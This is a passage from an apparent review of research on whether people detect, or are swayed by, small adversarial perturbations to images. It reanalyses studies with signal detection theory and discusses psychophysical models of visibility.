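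People almost always missed the smallest perturbations, but they flagged more than half of the images at ε = 4 and over 80% at ε = 8. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that weak perturbations are more dangerous, and their tests on models support this. An ordinary ResNet50 correctly classified 73.7% of the unperturbed bird images but only 0.15% at ε = 1, so strengthening the perturbation gains an attacker almost nothing against that model. With standard adversarial training, the same network scored 27.8% at ε = 1 and 4.6% at ε = 8. The stronger attack fools the trained model on another 23% of images, but people usually notice it.

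The paper plots the rates for all five strengths, but its text gives only these rough figures. The sensitivity they imply depends on the false-alarm rate. The table uses hit rates of exactly 50% and 80%, so each d′ is a lower limit.

| False-alarm rate | d′ at ε = 4 | d′ at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 | 2.49 |
| 10% | 1.28 | 2.12 |
| 20% | 0.84 | 1.68 |
| 30% | 0.52 | 1.37 |

The bottom row is hard to reconcile with the results at ε = 1. If people rarely flagged images at ε = 1, they must have rarely flagged untouched ones too, unless faint noise made pictures look more genuine. So d′ at ε = 8 was probably at least 1.7.

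Two features of the design may have raised the hit rates. Four in five images were altered, which could have made participants readier to answer "perturbed", a shift in their criterion only. Each bird also appeared five times, so participants could compare an image with a cleaner version they remembered, which someone who sees each picture once can't do. This could have improved the participants' sensitivity.

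### From two hit rates to a detection curve

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* reports both hits and false alarms from a human study of M-Attack-V2, an attack on AI models that take images as well as text. Participants labelled 50 images, half of them altered, as "perturbed" or "clean". The percentages are averages over ten groups of participants.

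| | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Altered images flagged | 27.4% | 42% |
| Untouched images flagged | 6.9% | 2% |
| d′ | 0.88 | 1.85 |

The paper emphasises that participants missed 58% of the altered images at ε = 16, even though they were looking for perturbations. But they were much more cautious about reporting them at that strength. With the 6.9% false-alarm rate seen at ε = 8, their sensitivity at ε = 16 would have given a hit rate of 64%. When ε doubled, the hit rate rose by only half, but d′ roughly doubled.

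These figures are enough to fit a simple detection curve. The first step is to convert them to d′. At ε = 8, for example, d′ = z(0.274) − z(0.069) = −0.60 + 1.48 = 0.88.

The second step relates d′ to ε. When ε is zero, nothing changes, so d′ must also be zero. The best-fitting straight line through the origin has a slope of 0.115. It gives a d′ of 0.92 at ε = 8 and 1.84 at ε = 16, close to the measured values.

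The last step is to choose a false-alarm rate F and turn d′ back into a hit rate:

P(flagged) = Φ(0.115 ε + z(F))

| False-alarm rate | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 | ε = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 13% | 42% | 95% |
| 5% | 12% | 23% | 58% | 98% |
| 20% | 35% | 53% | 84% | almost 100% |

Viewers flag half of the altered images at a strength of about 18 when their false alarm rate is 2%, 14 when it is 5% and 7 when it is 20%. The images and the viewers' eyesight are the same in every row.

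This fit is rough. Two measured strengths cannot show that the relation is a straight line, and the columns for 4 and 32 are extrapolations. Averaging over people with different criteria also tends to make d′ too low. Researchers measuring such a curve collect far more data per person. *Assessing invariance to affine transformations in image quality metrics* (2024) estimated the level of distortion that people detect 75% of the time from 1,500 forced choices, made by five observers who each judged 20 levels 15 times.

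### Pairs that always differ

*An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization* (Xu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) describes perturbations, intended to be unnoticeable, that people could add to their own photographs to stop image generators from learning their faces. For each perturbation budget ε, 26 volunteers compared 30 pairs of face photographs, each an original beside its altered copy. They could answer that the first was perturbed, that the second was, or that both were the same. They were right 35% of the time at ε = 4, 60.8% at ε = 8 and 88.3% at ε = 16.

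Xu and colleagues treat 35% as chance because there were three possible answers. But every pair contained an altered image, so "the same" was never correct. Volunteers who saw no difference would score 0% if they always said so and about 50% if they always picked a side, so the chance score depends on how willing people are to guess. They also cite a negative Z-score at ε = 4 as evidence that the images were indistinguishable. But the paper's Z-scores are close to the inverse normal CDF of the share of correct answers, so a negative value means only that fewer than half of the answers were right.

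Without identical pairs in the test, the data cannot show whether a score of 35% correct reflects pure guessing or high sensitivity. Suppose, using signal detection theory, that volunteers pick a side only when the evidence in the two images differs by more than some margin. If they would also have picked a side on 70% of identical pairs, a score of 35% is pure guessing and d′ is zero. If they would have done so on only 10%, that score implies a d′ of about 1.8, which would give 90% correct in a forced-choice test.

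The guess rate also affects any curve through the three scores. *Learning to Observe* (2019) gives the usual formula:

Ψ(ε) = γ + (1 − γ) f(ε)

Here γ is the guess rate, and f is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 with an adjustable position and slope. If γ = 0 and f is a cumulative normal curve in log ε, the formula fits all three scores to within four percentage points, and the midpoint of f is at ε = 5.8. If γ = 1/3, the chance level the paper assumes, the midpoint is between 9 and 10.

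*IAP* (2025), which tests attacks that change only a small patch of an image, has the same problem. Its 28 participants, all with a background in machine learning, compared ten pairs of images from each of two attacks and could answer "left", "right", "both clean" or "both adversarial". They identified the altered image in 94.5% of pairs for an existing attack and in 4.2% for the paper's own. Again, every pair contained exactly one altered image, so guessing between left and right would have scored 50%. The 4.2% score means that participants mostly chose "both clean". The obvious patches in the other half of the test may have encouraged this by leading them to expect that an altered image would be easy to recognise.

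In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) showed online workers two images in succession, each for a tenth of a second, and asked whether they were completely identical. Fifty workers completed about 138,000 trials, half of which used identical pairs. For the weakest perturbations, their accuracy was 51%, where guessing gives 50%. They got 97.4% right on attention checks, which showed two entirely different pictures.

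Those perturbations had an ε of 1 in the L2 norm, with colour values from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 pixel image, a perturbation of this size would change each colour value by about two thirds of a level, which is less than the smallest change an 8-bit file can store. The result is therefore not evidence about L∞ budgets of 4 or 8.

The workers who scored 51% may still have seen something, because same/different scores rise very slowly at first as d′ increases. If viewers judge by the size of the difference between two noisy impressions, and the 51% is not due to luck, it corresponds to a d′ of about 0.4. That would give about 60% correct in a forced-choice test. An image can also affect a viewer who reports no change, and Guo and colleagues found that neurons in monkeys' visual cortex responded to perturbations of this size.

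### Different attacks at the same budget

Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that some images at a distance of exactly ε from an original look obviously different from it, while others take a long time to tell apart. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* illustrates this range by comparing four attacks at ε = 16. Participants picked AnyAttack's images 84% of the time. The lowest shares were 32% for M-Attack-V2 and 30% for M-Attack.

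These shares give a rough estimate of how much attacks differ in detectability. If each person applied one cut-off to every image, the difference between two attacks in z equals their difference in d′. For AnyAttack and M-Attack, that difference is 0.99 + 0.52, or about 1.5. In the yes/no test, M-Attack-V2 images at ε = 16 differed from untouched images by a d′ of 1.85. The choice of attack can therefore affect detectability almost as much as the presence of a perturbation.

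In *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2020) designed an attack around such differences. They calculate the entropy of the grey values around each pixel, which is zero in a uniform area and high where many different values occur. The attack changes only the pixels where entropy exceeds a cut-off, so the noise goes into detailed texture and stays out of smooth areas such as a clear sky.

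Thirty-five participants looked at 240 pairs of images for five seconds each and answered "identical" or "different". A third of the pairs were identical. The rest showed an original with either a standard adversarial example or a textured one, and both kinds made the Inception V3 classifier at least 99% certain of a wrong label. Participants almost always recognised identical pairs as identical, so false alarms were rare. They noticed the standard attack in more than half of its pairs and the textured one in fewer than half. The effect size, Cohen's d, was about 2.29, which is very large. (Cohen's d compares participants' average scores and is not a d′.)

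The two attacks did not have equal norms, but the difference probably strengthens the result. An attack that can alter fewer pixels must change each one more to be equally effective, so the less visible attack probably had the larger L∞ norm.

In the study by Göpfert and colleagues, texture made the noise much harder to see but not invisible. Participants called a textured example and its original identical significantly less often than they did two truly identical images. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that people do not perceive the difference.

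### Budgets chosen by eye

*Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015) put the L∞ limit of visibility at about 100 for one attack and 15 for another, based on looking at examples. Participants in the bird survey flagged most images at 4.

Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, also judged by eye whether changes were noticeable. They studied software that decides whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a paper ballot. A compromised printing company could add faint noise to an empty bubble so that the software counts it as marked. On a screen, the team considered changes of up to 8 levels unnoticeable and began to notice them at 16. On paper, they considered changes of 16 levels unnoticeable as well.

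The six election security experts in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* also looked at printed examples. They accepted changes of up to 16 levels by majority vote, and they accepted changes of up to 64 levels when these affected no more than 20 of a bubble image's 2,000 pixels.

Printing helps to explain such generous limits. Mahmood and colleagues note that laser printers imitate grey with patterns of dots, so even untouched bubbles come out darker and noisier than on screen, and this noise can hide an attack. Printing and scanning also change the attack. In the experts' study, the scanned L∞ perturbation differed from the digital one by 0.062 (root mean square), or about 16 levels. That is as large as the entire budget, so the experts saw something quite different on paper from a 16-level perturbation on a screen.

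The experts' paper reports no detection rates and no judgements of clean ballots, so readers can't calculate d′ from it. A majority vote is also a weak test. If every viewer had a 30% chance of noticing the noise, there would be about a three in four chance that at least four of six independent experts missed it. For an election, even a much lower detection rate could matter, because an attacker may need to alter many ballots. If one voter in a thousand noticed something odd, the chance that nobody noticed across 5,000 altered ballots would be less than 1%.

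### Why the rates differ

At ε = 8, people flagged over 80% of the altered birds but only 27.4% of the M-Attack-V2 images. A difference in criterion could explain some of this gap, but probably not all. With a d′ of 0.88, viewers who caught 80% of altered images would also flag nearly half of the untouched ones. Participants in the bird survey almost always missed perturbations at ε = 1, so they were surely not that quick to say "perturbed" and must have been more sensitive to the changes they saw.

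Several things could explain this, and we cannot tell from the two studies which ones do. The bird survey taught its participants what the noise looked like and showed them every photograph five times. The attacks produced different patterns of noise. Many bird photographs also have smooth, blurred backgrounds, where noise should stand out if Göpfert and colleagues are right that texture hides it.

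*RAID* reports an average LPIPS distance of 0.09 between original and altered images at ε = 8, with a standard deviation of 0.07. The same budget therefore distorts some images several times as much as others by this measure.

The 60.8% rate for faces at ε = 8 lies between the other two, but it comes from a different task. Seeing the original alongside should make a change easier to find, while the option to answer "the same" lowers the score of anyone who is unsure. Viewing time also matters, because people can search two images for differences in five seconds but not in a tenth of a second.

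Detection also varies with the display and the observer. The ballot researchers could see a 16-level change on a screen but not on paper. Among the volunteers who judged faces at ε = 8, individual Z-scores averaged 0.28, with a standard deviation of 0.34. Someone one standard deviation below the average would have scored about 48%, and someone one above it about 73%. Differences in eyesight or caution explain only part of this spread. Each person judged only 30 pairs at that strength, so chance alone would produce about half of the variance.

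### Chance scores in small samples

Xu and colleagues take the score of 35% at ε = 4 as confirmation that the perturbations are "visually indistinguishable in practice". A score at chance would not establish this, even in a test with a clear chance level. Suppose ten people each complete ten forced-choice trials and together get 50 of the 100 right. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 60%, and 60% correct corresponds to a d′ of 0.36. The result is therefore consistent with both complete invisibility and a modest ability to detect the change. To claim invisibility, the experimenter would need an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any detection rate large enough to matter.

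More trials with the same ten people would narrow the interval for those ten, but would not show how well other people see the change. Average accuracy can also be close to chance even when some images are conspicuous. If one altered image in ten is obvious and the other nine are invisible, viewers will average 55% correct, and a test with 100 trials will usually fail to distinguish that from guessing. An attacker who sends a thousand such images would still send about a hundred obvious ones.

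## Small perturbations that sway human choices

Perturbations that people barely notice can still affect the visual system, as Guo and colleagues found in monkeys. Other teams have looked for effects on human choices. They ask participants what an image shows or which of two images looks more like a cat, not whether an image is altered, and check whether the answers lean in the direction of the attack.

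### Brief glimpses of strong perturbations

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people photographs for 63 or 71 milliseconds, each followed by a rapid series of random high-contrast patterns. Participants then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". People make mistakes even on unaltered photographs after such a short glimpse, which makes a small additional effect from a perturbation easier to measure.

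The team built each perturbation against ten networks at once, because an attack that fools many networks is more likely to fool another system. They also gave each network a first layer that blurs the image roughly as the eye does away from the centre of gaze. They chose an L∞ budget of 32 levels so that the changes would be noticeable.

Any noise can make a picture harder to read, so lower accuracy alone would not show that the attack works on people as it does on networks. As a control, the team flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph. This keeps the strength and texture of the noise almost the same, but the noise no longer lines up with the picture. The flipped noise changed the answers of two networks outside the original ten on fewer than 1.5% of images, while the original perturbations succeeded on 57% to 89%. People also made more mistakes with the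 original perturbations than with the flipped ones.

In another condition, ε was slightly larger, at 40, and neither label was correct. For example, participants saw an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and had to call it a cat or a dog. They chose the attack's target more than half the time in all three pairs of categories. Noise that merely obscured the aeroplane would not favour one wrong answer over the other.

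In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) begin with an experiment whose participants and set-up match those of the 2018 study. The attack raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the flipped control (95% confidence interval). They note that the perturbation budget was much larger than usual, and that the original noise might cover the parts of an animal that matter most, while flipped noise covers something else. When 50 other people had unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, the error rate was still 13.5% with the attack and 8.9% with the control, so some of the original effect may come from noise hiding the animal.

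### Pairs of images with no time limit

In their next three experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues used budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels and let people look for as long as they liked. A viewer with unlimited time normally names the object, and a faint perturbation has no chance to affect the answer. They therefore showed people two altered copies of the same photograph and asked which looked more like a member of some category. Both copies show the same object, so the object cannot decide the answer.

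| Experiment | Participants | The two copies | Choices in the attack's direction, average over all budgets (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 389 | A cat made more cat-like to the networks, and the same cat made less so | 53–55% |
| 3 | 396 | Another object perturbed towards "cat", and the same perturbation mirrored left to right | 55–57% |
| 4 | 389 | Another object perturbed towards "cat", and the same object perturbed towards "truck" | 55–57% |

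Cats are one example of the categories tested, which also included dogs, birds and bottles. Every category produced a bias above chance in every experiment, though the size of the bias varied by category.

Experiment 2 has the most natural question, but a perturbation might make a cat look more cat-like just by sharpening the picture. Experiment 3 controls for this with mirrored noise, so that the two perturbations match in strength and texture. Mirroring is a stricter control than turning the noise upside down because the left and right halves of a photograph tend to resemble each other more than the top and bottom do.

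In a separate test, however, people judged the attacked images to be more distorted than those with mirrored noise, even though mirroring a perturbation leaves every Lp norm unchanged. This is further evidence against using norms to measure visibility. It also means participants may simply have picked the more distorted image. Veerabadran and colleagues report that distortion did not explain the choices, and Experiment 4 provides a stronger check.

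There, participants saw the same kind of pair but were asked to pick the more cat-like image in some blocks and the more truck-like one in others. Someone who always prefers the noisier copy will be right under one question and wrong under the other, averaging 50%. A score above 50% requires the choice to change with the question. The question can sound absurd, though, since neither of two pictures of an omelette looks much like a cat.

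The team built the attacks against six networks and made them withstand rotation, shifting and shrinking, because people at home view images at different angles and distances. Typical benchmark attacks are not built this way. An attack built against a single network, without these precautions, might sway people less under the same limit on perturbation size.

A fifth experiment, with 396 people and ε = 16, compared two perturbed copies of an image. One was perturbed using convolutional networks, which build up an image from small neighbouring patches, and the other using self-attention networks, which can relate distant parts of an image directly. Participants picked the self-attention copy as more like the target category about 60% to 63% of the time. Its perturbations contained more edges, and people tended to choose the copy with the stronger edges. But this experiment did not switch the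 question, so some people may simply have preferred the image with more visible structure. When the team tested each kind of network with the switched question, the bias was 51.5% for convolution and 52.5% for self-attention, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### How large the bias is

At ε = 2 in Experiment 4, people made the choice the attack was designed to produce 52% of the time. A network that the team had not used to build the attack did so 85.3% of the time.

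A bias of two percentage points is measurable because so many people took part, each completing 96 scored trials. If these were divided equally among the four budgets, the group made about 9,300 choices at ε = 2, and the standard error from guessing alone would be about half a percentage point. In the study's test, which allows for differences between participants, the result was 3.45 standard errors above chance. The bias at this budget was also reliable in the other two experiments.

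The forced-choice formula converts 52% to a d′ of √2 × z(0.52) = 1.414 × 0.050, or about 0.07, and the network's 85.3% to about 1.5. Here, d′ measures how well people tell the two directions of attack apart, not how well they tell altered images from untouched ones. Inattention explains little of the gap between people and the network, because if people had guessed blindly on a tenth of the trials, their rate on the rest would still be only 52.2%.

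The bias grows with ε. The average over all four budgets in Experiment 4 was about 56%, which implies about 57% at the three larger budgets. These figures are too imprecise to show whether the bias rises in proportion to ε, but they show no sign of a threshold at which it suddenly begins.

Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that an effect too weak to matter for one person could be reliable across a population. A majority vote shows how many people this would take. If each of n viewers independently chooses in the attack's direction with probability p, the majority will do so 95% of the time when

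(p − 0.5) √n / √(p(1 − p)) = 1.645

For p = 0.52, n is about 1,700. For p = 0.56, it is about 185.

This calculation assumes that every viewer has the same 52% chance of choosing in the attack's direction on a given pair and that viewers' errors are independent. But 52% is an average over many pairs. Suppose the rate were 56% for half of the pairs and 48% for the other half. A majority of 1,700 viewers would then choose in the attack's direction on nearly all of the first half but only 5% of the second, or about 52% overall, which is no more reliable than one viewer. Veerabadran and colleagues found that some images had consistent effects on separate groups of people and that the size of the effect varied, so the assumption of equal rates is doubtful.

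### Reporting, bias and misclassification

An alteration can affect a viewer's answers in several ways, and experiments often measure only one of them.

| Outcome | What the viewer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting an alteration | Says that the image has been changed | 27.4% of M-Attack-V2 images at ε = 8, with 6.9% false alarms |
| Bias | Leans towards the attack's target when forced to choose | 52% of choices at ε = 2 |
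| Misclassification | Gives the image the wrong label | 97% of the digits that Sharif and colleagues' team edited by hand |

Each can happen without the others. People who misread the hand-edited digits probably suspected nothing. Heavy film grain on a photograph of a cat is obvious, but it doesn't make the cat look more like a truck. In the experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues, perturbations swayed people's choices between paired images, but even at ε = 16 they caused relatively few errors when people had to name a single image.

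Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, draw a useful distinction between looking like something and looking to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone mistaking it for one. Bias concerns what an image resembles, whereas misclassification concerns what it appears to be. Most image classifiers cannot express this difference because they must divide their probability among the labels they have.

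Veerabadran and colleagues measured bias, so their results concern a threshold of influence, the size below which a perturbation has no effect on choices. If such a threshold exists, it must be below two levels for at least some people and images. The threshold for reporting an alteration could still be higher. The experiment did not test this, because both images in each pair were altered and participants did not have to say whether either had been tampered with.

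Elsayed and Mozer write that participants typically felt their choices were arbitrary, and suggest that people used visual signals too weak to produce confidence or awareness (*Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, 2024). This is plausible, but the feeling was about which picture looked more like a cat. Someone could see that two pictures differ and still have no idea which one is more cat-like.

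The bias sets a lower bound on how detectable the perturbation is. If the two copies produced identical responses in the visual system, people would choose each half of the time. A choice rate of 52% means that someone who made perfect use of the visual system's responses could tell the copies apart at least 52% of the time. The best achievable rate could be far higher, because asking about cats may draw on only a small part of the difference between the responses. Visibility also does not appear to predict bias well. Veerabadran and colleagues found no good evidence that perturbations with a larger effect on structural similarity swayed people more.

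### The dispute over guessing a machine's label

Forced choices can reveal weak effects, but they can also make people and machines seem to agree more than they do. Zhou and Firestone ran eight experiments with 1,800 participants, most of whom had to guess what label a machine had given to an odd image. Many of these were "fooling" images, patterns with no obvious object that a network confidently labels as, for example, a bagel or a robin. Others were altered digits, photographs with a visible patch of noise in one corner, and computer-rendered objects with misleading textures.

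They concluded that people could reliably anticipate the machine's answers, and for most experiments they reported the share of participants who did better than chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data and calculated how often people agreed with the machine.

| Task | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Agreement by guessing |
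|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling image, machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Fooling image, machine's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Fooling image, 48 labels | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Altered digit, nine possible answers | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photograph with a noisy corner, two labels | 87% | 73% | 50% |

The two measures differ most when there are many options. With 48 images and 48 labels, a participant whose choices matched the machine's on two images counted as agreeing with it, and so did half of those with one match. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that 45% of blindfolded participants would pass this test. None of the 335 real participants in the two experiments with 48 labels agreed with the machine on more than half of the images. Still, 10% agreement is about five times the chance rate, so people did detect something in the images.

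Dujmović and colleagues argue that this was mostly superficial resemblance. The network labels one fooling image, which contains a glowing orange curve, as a volcano. Among randomly chosen labels, "volcano" may be the only sensible answer, so the team instead offered it alongside "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". With ten images and rival labels chosen this way, people agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, where guessing gives 25%. With random rivals, they agreed 49.8% of the time.

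They also made new static-like images with a gradient attack and asked people which of three best matched a category. Agreement was at chance, and no image scored significantly above it. They then tested images that at least nine of ten networks labelled identically. People agreed with the networks well above chance when the rival labels were random, but slightly below chance when those labels were well chosen.

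This last result weakens a conjecture by Zhou and Firestone, who proposed that if noise is visible and fools many capable systems, people will tend to judge that the image resembles the attack's target. Some resemblance seems to remain, since people preferred the target to random alternatives, but it is often too general to distinguish the target from labels for objects with similar colours or shapes.

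Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could see the target in images with minute changes to every pixel, even in a forced choice, and gave the example of the well-known panda that a network labels a gibbon. The later results at ε = 2 suggest that this doubt was too strong for some small perturbations, but they do not settle the case of the panda, where the change is even smaller. The criticism of the 2019 experiments does not undermine the later ones in the same way, because Veerabadran and colleagues report the average rate of choice, and switching the question controls for a general preference for one image. Their results do not show that people recognise a cat, since a bias of two points could come from a vague hint of fur or ears.

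### Random and guided changes of the same size

Larger perturbations can change the label people give, but their effect depends greatly on direction. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed 119 online participants images for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among nine animal categories. Some perturbations came from an ordinary network and others from adversarially trained networks, all within a given L2 budget.

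In the supplement to *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, people mislabelled 11.6% of clean images and 13.4% of images with random noise at an L2 norm of 30. Perturbations from an ordinary network also had little effect. But when an adversarially trained network guided perturbations of the same norm, about 90% of answers differed from the original category. When the perturbations targeted a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected by chance.

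A limit on the L2 norm is therefore a poor guide to whether people will keep the original label. Gaziv and colleagues call their budget of 30 low because two natural photographs typically lie about 130 apart, but it is large by the standards of robustness research. Spread evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel image, a norm of 30 changes each colour value by nearly 20 levels. It is also about five times the largest L2 norm that RobustBench's ImageNet budget of 4/255 allows at that image size.

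At a budget of 20, the rate of changed labels stayed broadly stable when images remained on screen for up to 800 milliseconds, so the effect was not limited to brief glimpses. The team did not ask whether the images looked altered, and viewers might well notice changes of this size. The new labels may also not all be mistakes. If an attack adds enough of a frog to a photograph of a dog, "frog" may be a reasonable answer, in which case the benchmark is wrong to assume that the true label stays the same.

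Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, give reasons for caution about concluding from these results that adversarially trained networks could stand in for human observers. They tested four such networks with 1,008 images from an image generator. They searched for images that one network confidently put in one category and a second network in another, then had 60 people choose between the two labels.

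Each network matched individual people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of other participants matched them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The average across the four networks had to be about 50%, because every choice agrees with exactly one of the two competing networks, but a single network could still have scored well above that. In a simulation where people's choices followed one network's probabilities, that network scored about 86% to 88%.

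A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that played no part in making the images. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues chose the images because robust networks disagreed about them, so agreement on ordinary photographs could be higher.

The generated images were not small perturbations of photographs, and the findings do not contradict those of Gaziv and colleagues. A robust network can find some changes that alter people's answers and still draw many category boundaries in different places than people do. Among the 17 networks, accuracy under attack did not reliably correlate with human agreement, so a better robustness score is no reason to trust a network's predictions of what people will see.

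## Models that predict whether a viewer will see a change

Image classifiers are unreliable models of human vision, even when they withstand attacks. Vision scientists have built a different kind of model from measurements of the faintest patterns people can detect. Engineers use these models to check whether compression or a faulty display will visibly damage a picture. Many of the models compare an original image with an altered copy and estimate how visible the difference is, so they could in principle replace the step function of a norm bound with a predicted probability of detection.

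### Probability summation

A simple model treats the visual system as many channels, each of which responds to one kind of pattern in one part of the image. Suppose a perturbation causes a change of size δi in channel i. Vision researchers often describe the channel's chance of detecting it with a Weibull curve:

Pi = 1 − exp(−|δi/αi|^β)

The scale αi is the size of change that the channel detects 63% of the time, and β determines how steeply the curve rises.

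The viewer misses the perturbation only if every channel misses it. If the channels are independent, the chance of this is the product of all their chances of missing, exp(−|δi/αi|^β). Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the viewer notices the perturbation with probability

P = 1 − exp(−Σ|δi/αi|^β)

This is probability summation. Extra channels give the viewer more chances to notice, even if the signal in each one is no stronger. When all channels have the same scale α, the formula becomes

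P = 1 − exp(−(‖δ‖β/α)^β)

Under these assumptions, the probability of detection depends only on the β-norm of the changes, where β is the steepness of the psychometric function. An Lp norm can therefore be the right measure of visibility if the assumptions hold and p equals β.

As an example, take β = 3.5 and let every change be 0.2 of its channel's scale.

| Channels changed | Σ\|δi/αi\|^β | Probability of detection |
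|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0036 | 0.4% |
| 200 | 0.72 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 3.6 | 97% |

The L∞ norm is the same in every row, so a bound on that norm treats the three perturbations as equally visible, although a viewer would almost always miss one and almost always notice another.

As β grows, the term for any change smaller than α shrinks towards zero, and the term for any change larger than α grows without limit. The formula then approaches an L∞ bound with a threshold at α. So the benchmark assumption is an extreme case of this model, in which each channel detects a change with probability either zero or one.

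In this model, β sets both the norm and the sharpness of the boundary. To raise detection from 10% to 90%, a perturbation must become 2.4 times stronger when β = 3.5 and 4.7 times stronger when β = 2. Probability summation therefore gives no basis for an L2 budget with a sharp boundary, like the one RobustBench uses, because the assumptions that produce an L2 norm also produce a very gradual curve.

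### Pixels, channels and the exponent

Pixels are not independent channels, because each channel in the visual system pools light from a patch of neighbouring pixels, and each pixel affects several channels that respond to finer or coarser detail. The δi in the formula are changes in the channels' responses, and the same-sized pixel changes can produce very different responses depending on where they fall. This could explain why people noticed changes around the cat's eyes sooner than equally large changes to scattered dots. Probability summation is consistent with that result, but it doesn't support a norm computed on pixels.

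The classical exponent is between 3 and 4. *Summation of perceptual cues in natural visual scenes* (To, Lovell and colleagues, 2008) cites earlier work in which an exponent of about 3.5 best predicted when people would detect combinations of striped patterns. *Seeing and Hearing a Word* gives the same figure as the typical steepness of the psychometric function in vision, and notes that researchers generally attribute it to probability summation. Of the few norms tested in the arrow-key experiment with adversarial images, the 3-norm did best on two of the three photographs.

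That match is suggestive at most, because the experiment measured pixel changes rather than channel responses. Similar exponents also turn up where probability summation cannot be the explanation. To and colleagues asked people to rate how different two photographs looked when they differed in one respect, such as an object's colour, or in two. If R1 and R2 are the ratings for the separate changes, the rule

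R3 = (R1^m + R2^m)^(1/m)

predicted the rating for both together best with m = 2.84, across 704 sets of images. Two changes rated 20 each should thus get about 25.5 together, and not 40. Most of the changes were easy to see, so a second change could hardly have raised the rating by giving viewers another chance to notice something. The data also do not pin the exponent down tightly, since simply taking the larger of the two ratings fitted almost as well.

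### Whether the brain adds the signals

This form of probability summation relies on high-threshold theory, which assumes that noise alone never triggers a channel. Meese and Summers (2007), in *Area summation in human vision at and above detection threshold*, point out that the theory's failure removes the usual justification for equating the norm's exponent with the steepness of the curve.

Signal detection theory offers a replacement model in which every channel is always noisy. In a forced-choice task, the viewer picks the display that produces the strongest response in any single channel. The contrast needed for detection then often falls with the fourth root of the number of channels that carry a signal, as it would if the channels were pooled with a 4-norm. But the exponent no longer has to match the steepness of the psychometric function.

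Detection also depends on which channels the viewer monitors. A channel with no signal can still produce the strongest response by chance, so monitoring irrelevant channels makes detection harder. *Speed tuning properties of mirror symmetry detection mechanisms*, a study of moving dots, assumes that observers monitor every channel that might respond to the speeds on display. Someone checking a photograph for an unknown perturbation can't narrow down the channels in this way.

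Meese and Summers argue for a different account, in which the brain adds the channels' signals. Suppose each channel's response grows as contrast a to the power 2.4, and each channel contributes its own noise. If n channels carry the same signal, the total signal is n·a^2.4, while independent noise grows only as √n. Sensitivity is the ratio of the two:

d′ ∝ √n · a^2.4

To keep d′ constant as n increases, a must fall in proportion to n^(−1/4.8). Although the brain was simply adding, a researcher who measured only thresholds would infer an exponent of 4.8, near the classical range.

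To distinguish between the accounts, Meese and Summers used two round patches of stripes with the same diameter. One had full contrast throughout, and in the other the contrast faded in and out in a soft chequerboard pattern. Seven students had to say which of two brief intervals contained the patch. Filling in the faint areas doubled the total contrast and let the students detect the stripes at a contrast about 1.8 times lower. The table compares their results with three models, and its last two columns give the steepness of the Weibull curve.

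| | Improvement from filling in | Steepness, chequered patch | Steepness, full patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1.79 times | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| Strongest channel, response proportional to contrast | 1.78 times | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Strongest channel, response grows as a^2.4 | 1.50 times | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Added signals, response grows as a^2.4 | 1.74 times | 3.1 | 3.1 |

A model that uses only the strongest channel can explain either the improvement or the steepness, but not both. A model that adds the signals fits both fairly well. This is good evidence about large, regular stripes, but adversarial noise is much less regular and may not engage the same process. Simple addition also doesn't work everywhere. In *Signal combination in flutter vibration perception*, a study of touch, a Minkowski rule with a fitted exponent had half the error of linear addition, though it had one extra free parameter.

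In the additive account, if the viewer monitors the same area however much of it changes, the noise stays constant and the exponent drops from 4.8 to 2.4. The best norm could therefore depend on whether the viewer knows where to look.

### From pixel values to visible contrast

Visible-difference predictors compute channel responses from the light on the screen. *HDR-VDP-3* (Mantiuk, Hammou and Hanji, 2023) describes one for still images that can estimate either detection or quality. *ColorVideoVDP* (Mantiuk, Hanji and colleagues, 2024) presents a related model that handles colour and video and predicts quality. Both models process the original and altered images in the same way before comparing them.

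The calculation begins with the display. The same pixel value produces different amounts of light on different screens, and reflections add more. Leaving aside a cap at the screen's maximum, ColorVideoVDP calculates luminance as

L = (Lpeak − Lblack) · E(v) + Lblack + k · Eamb/π

Here E converts the stored value v into a share of full brightness, k is the reflectivity of the screen, and Eamb is the room's illumination in lux. For a screen with a peak of 300 candelas per square metre, a negligible black level and a reflectivity of 0.01, the formula gives these increases in luminance for a change of eight levels:

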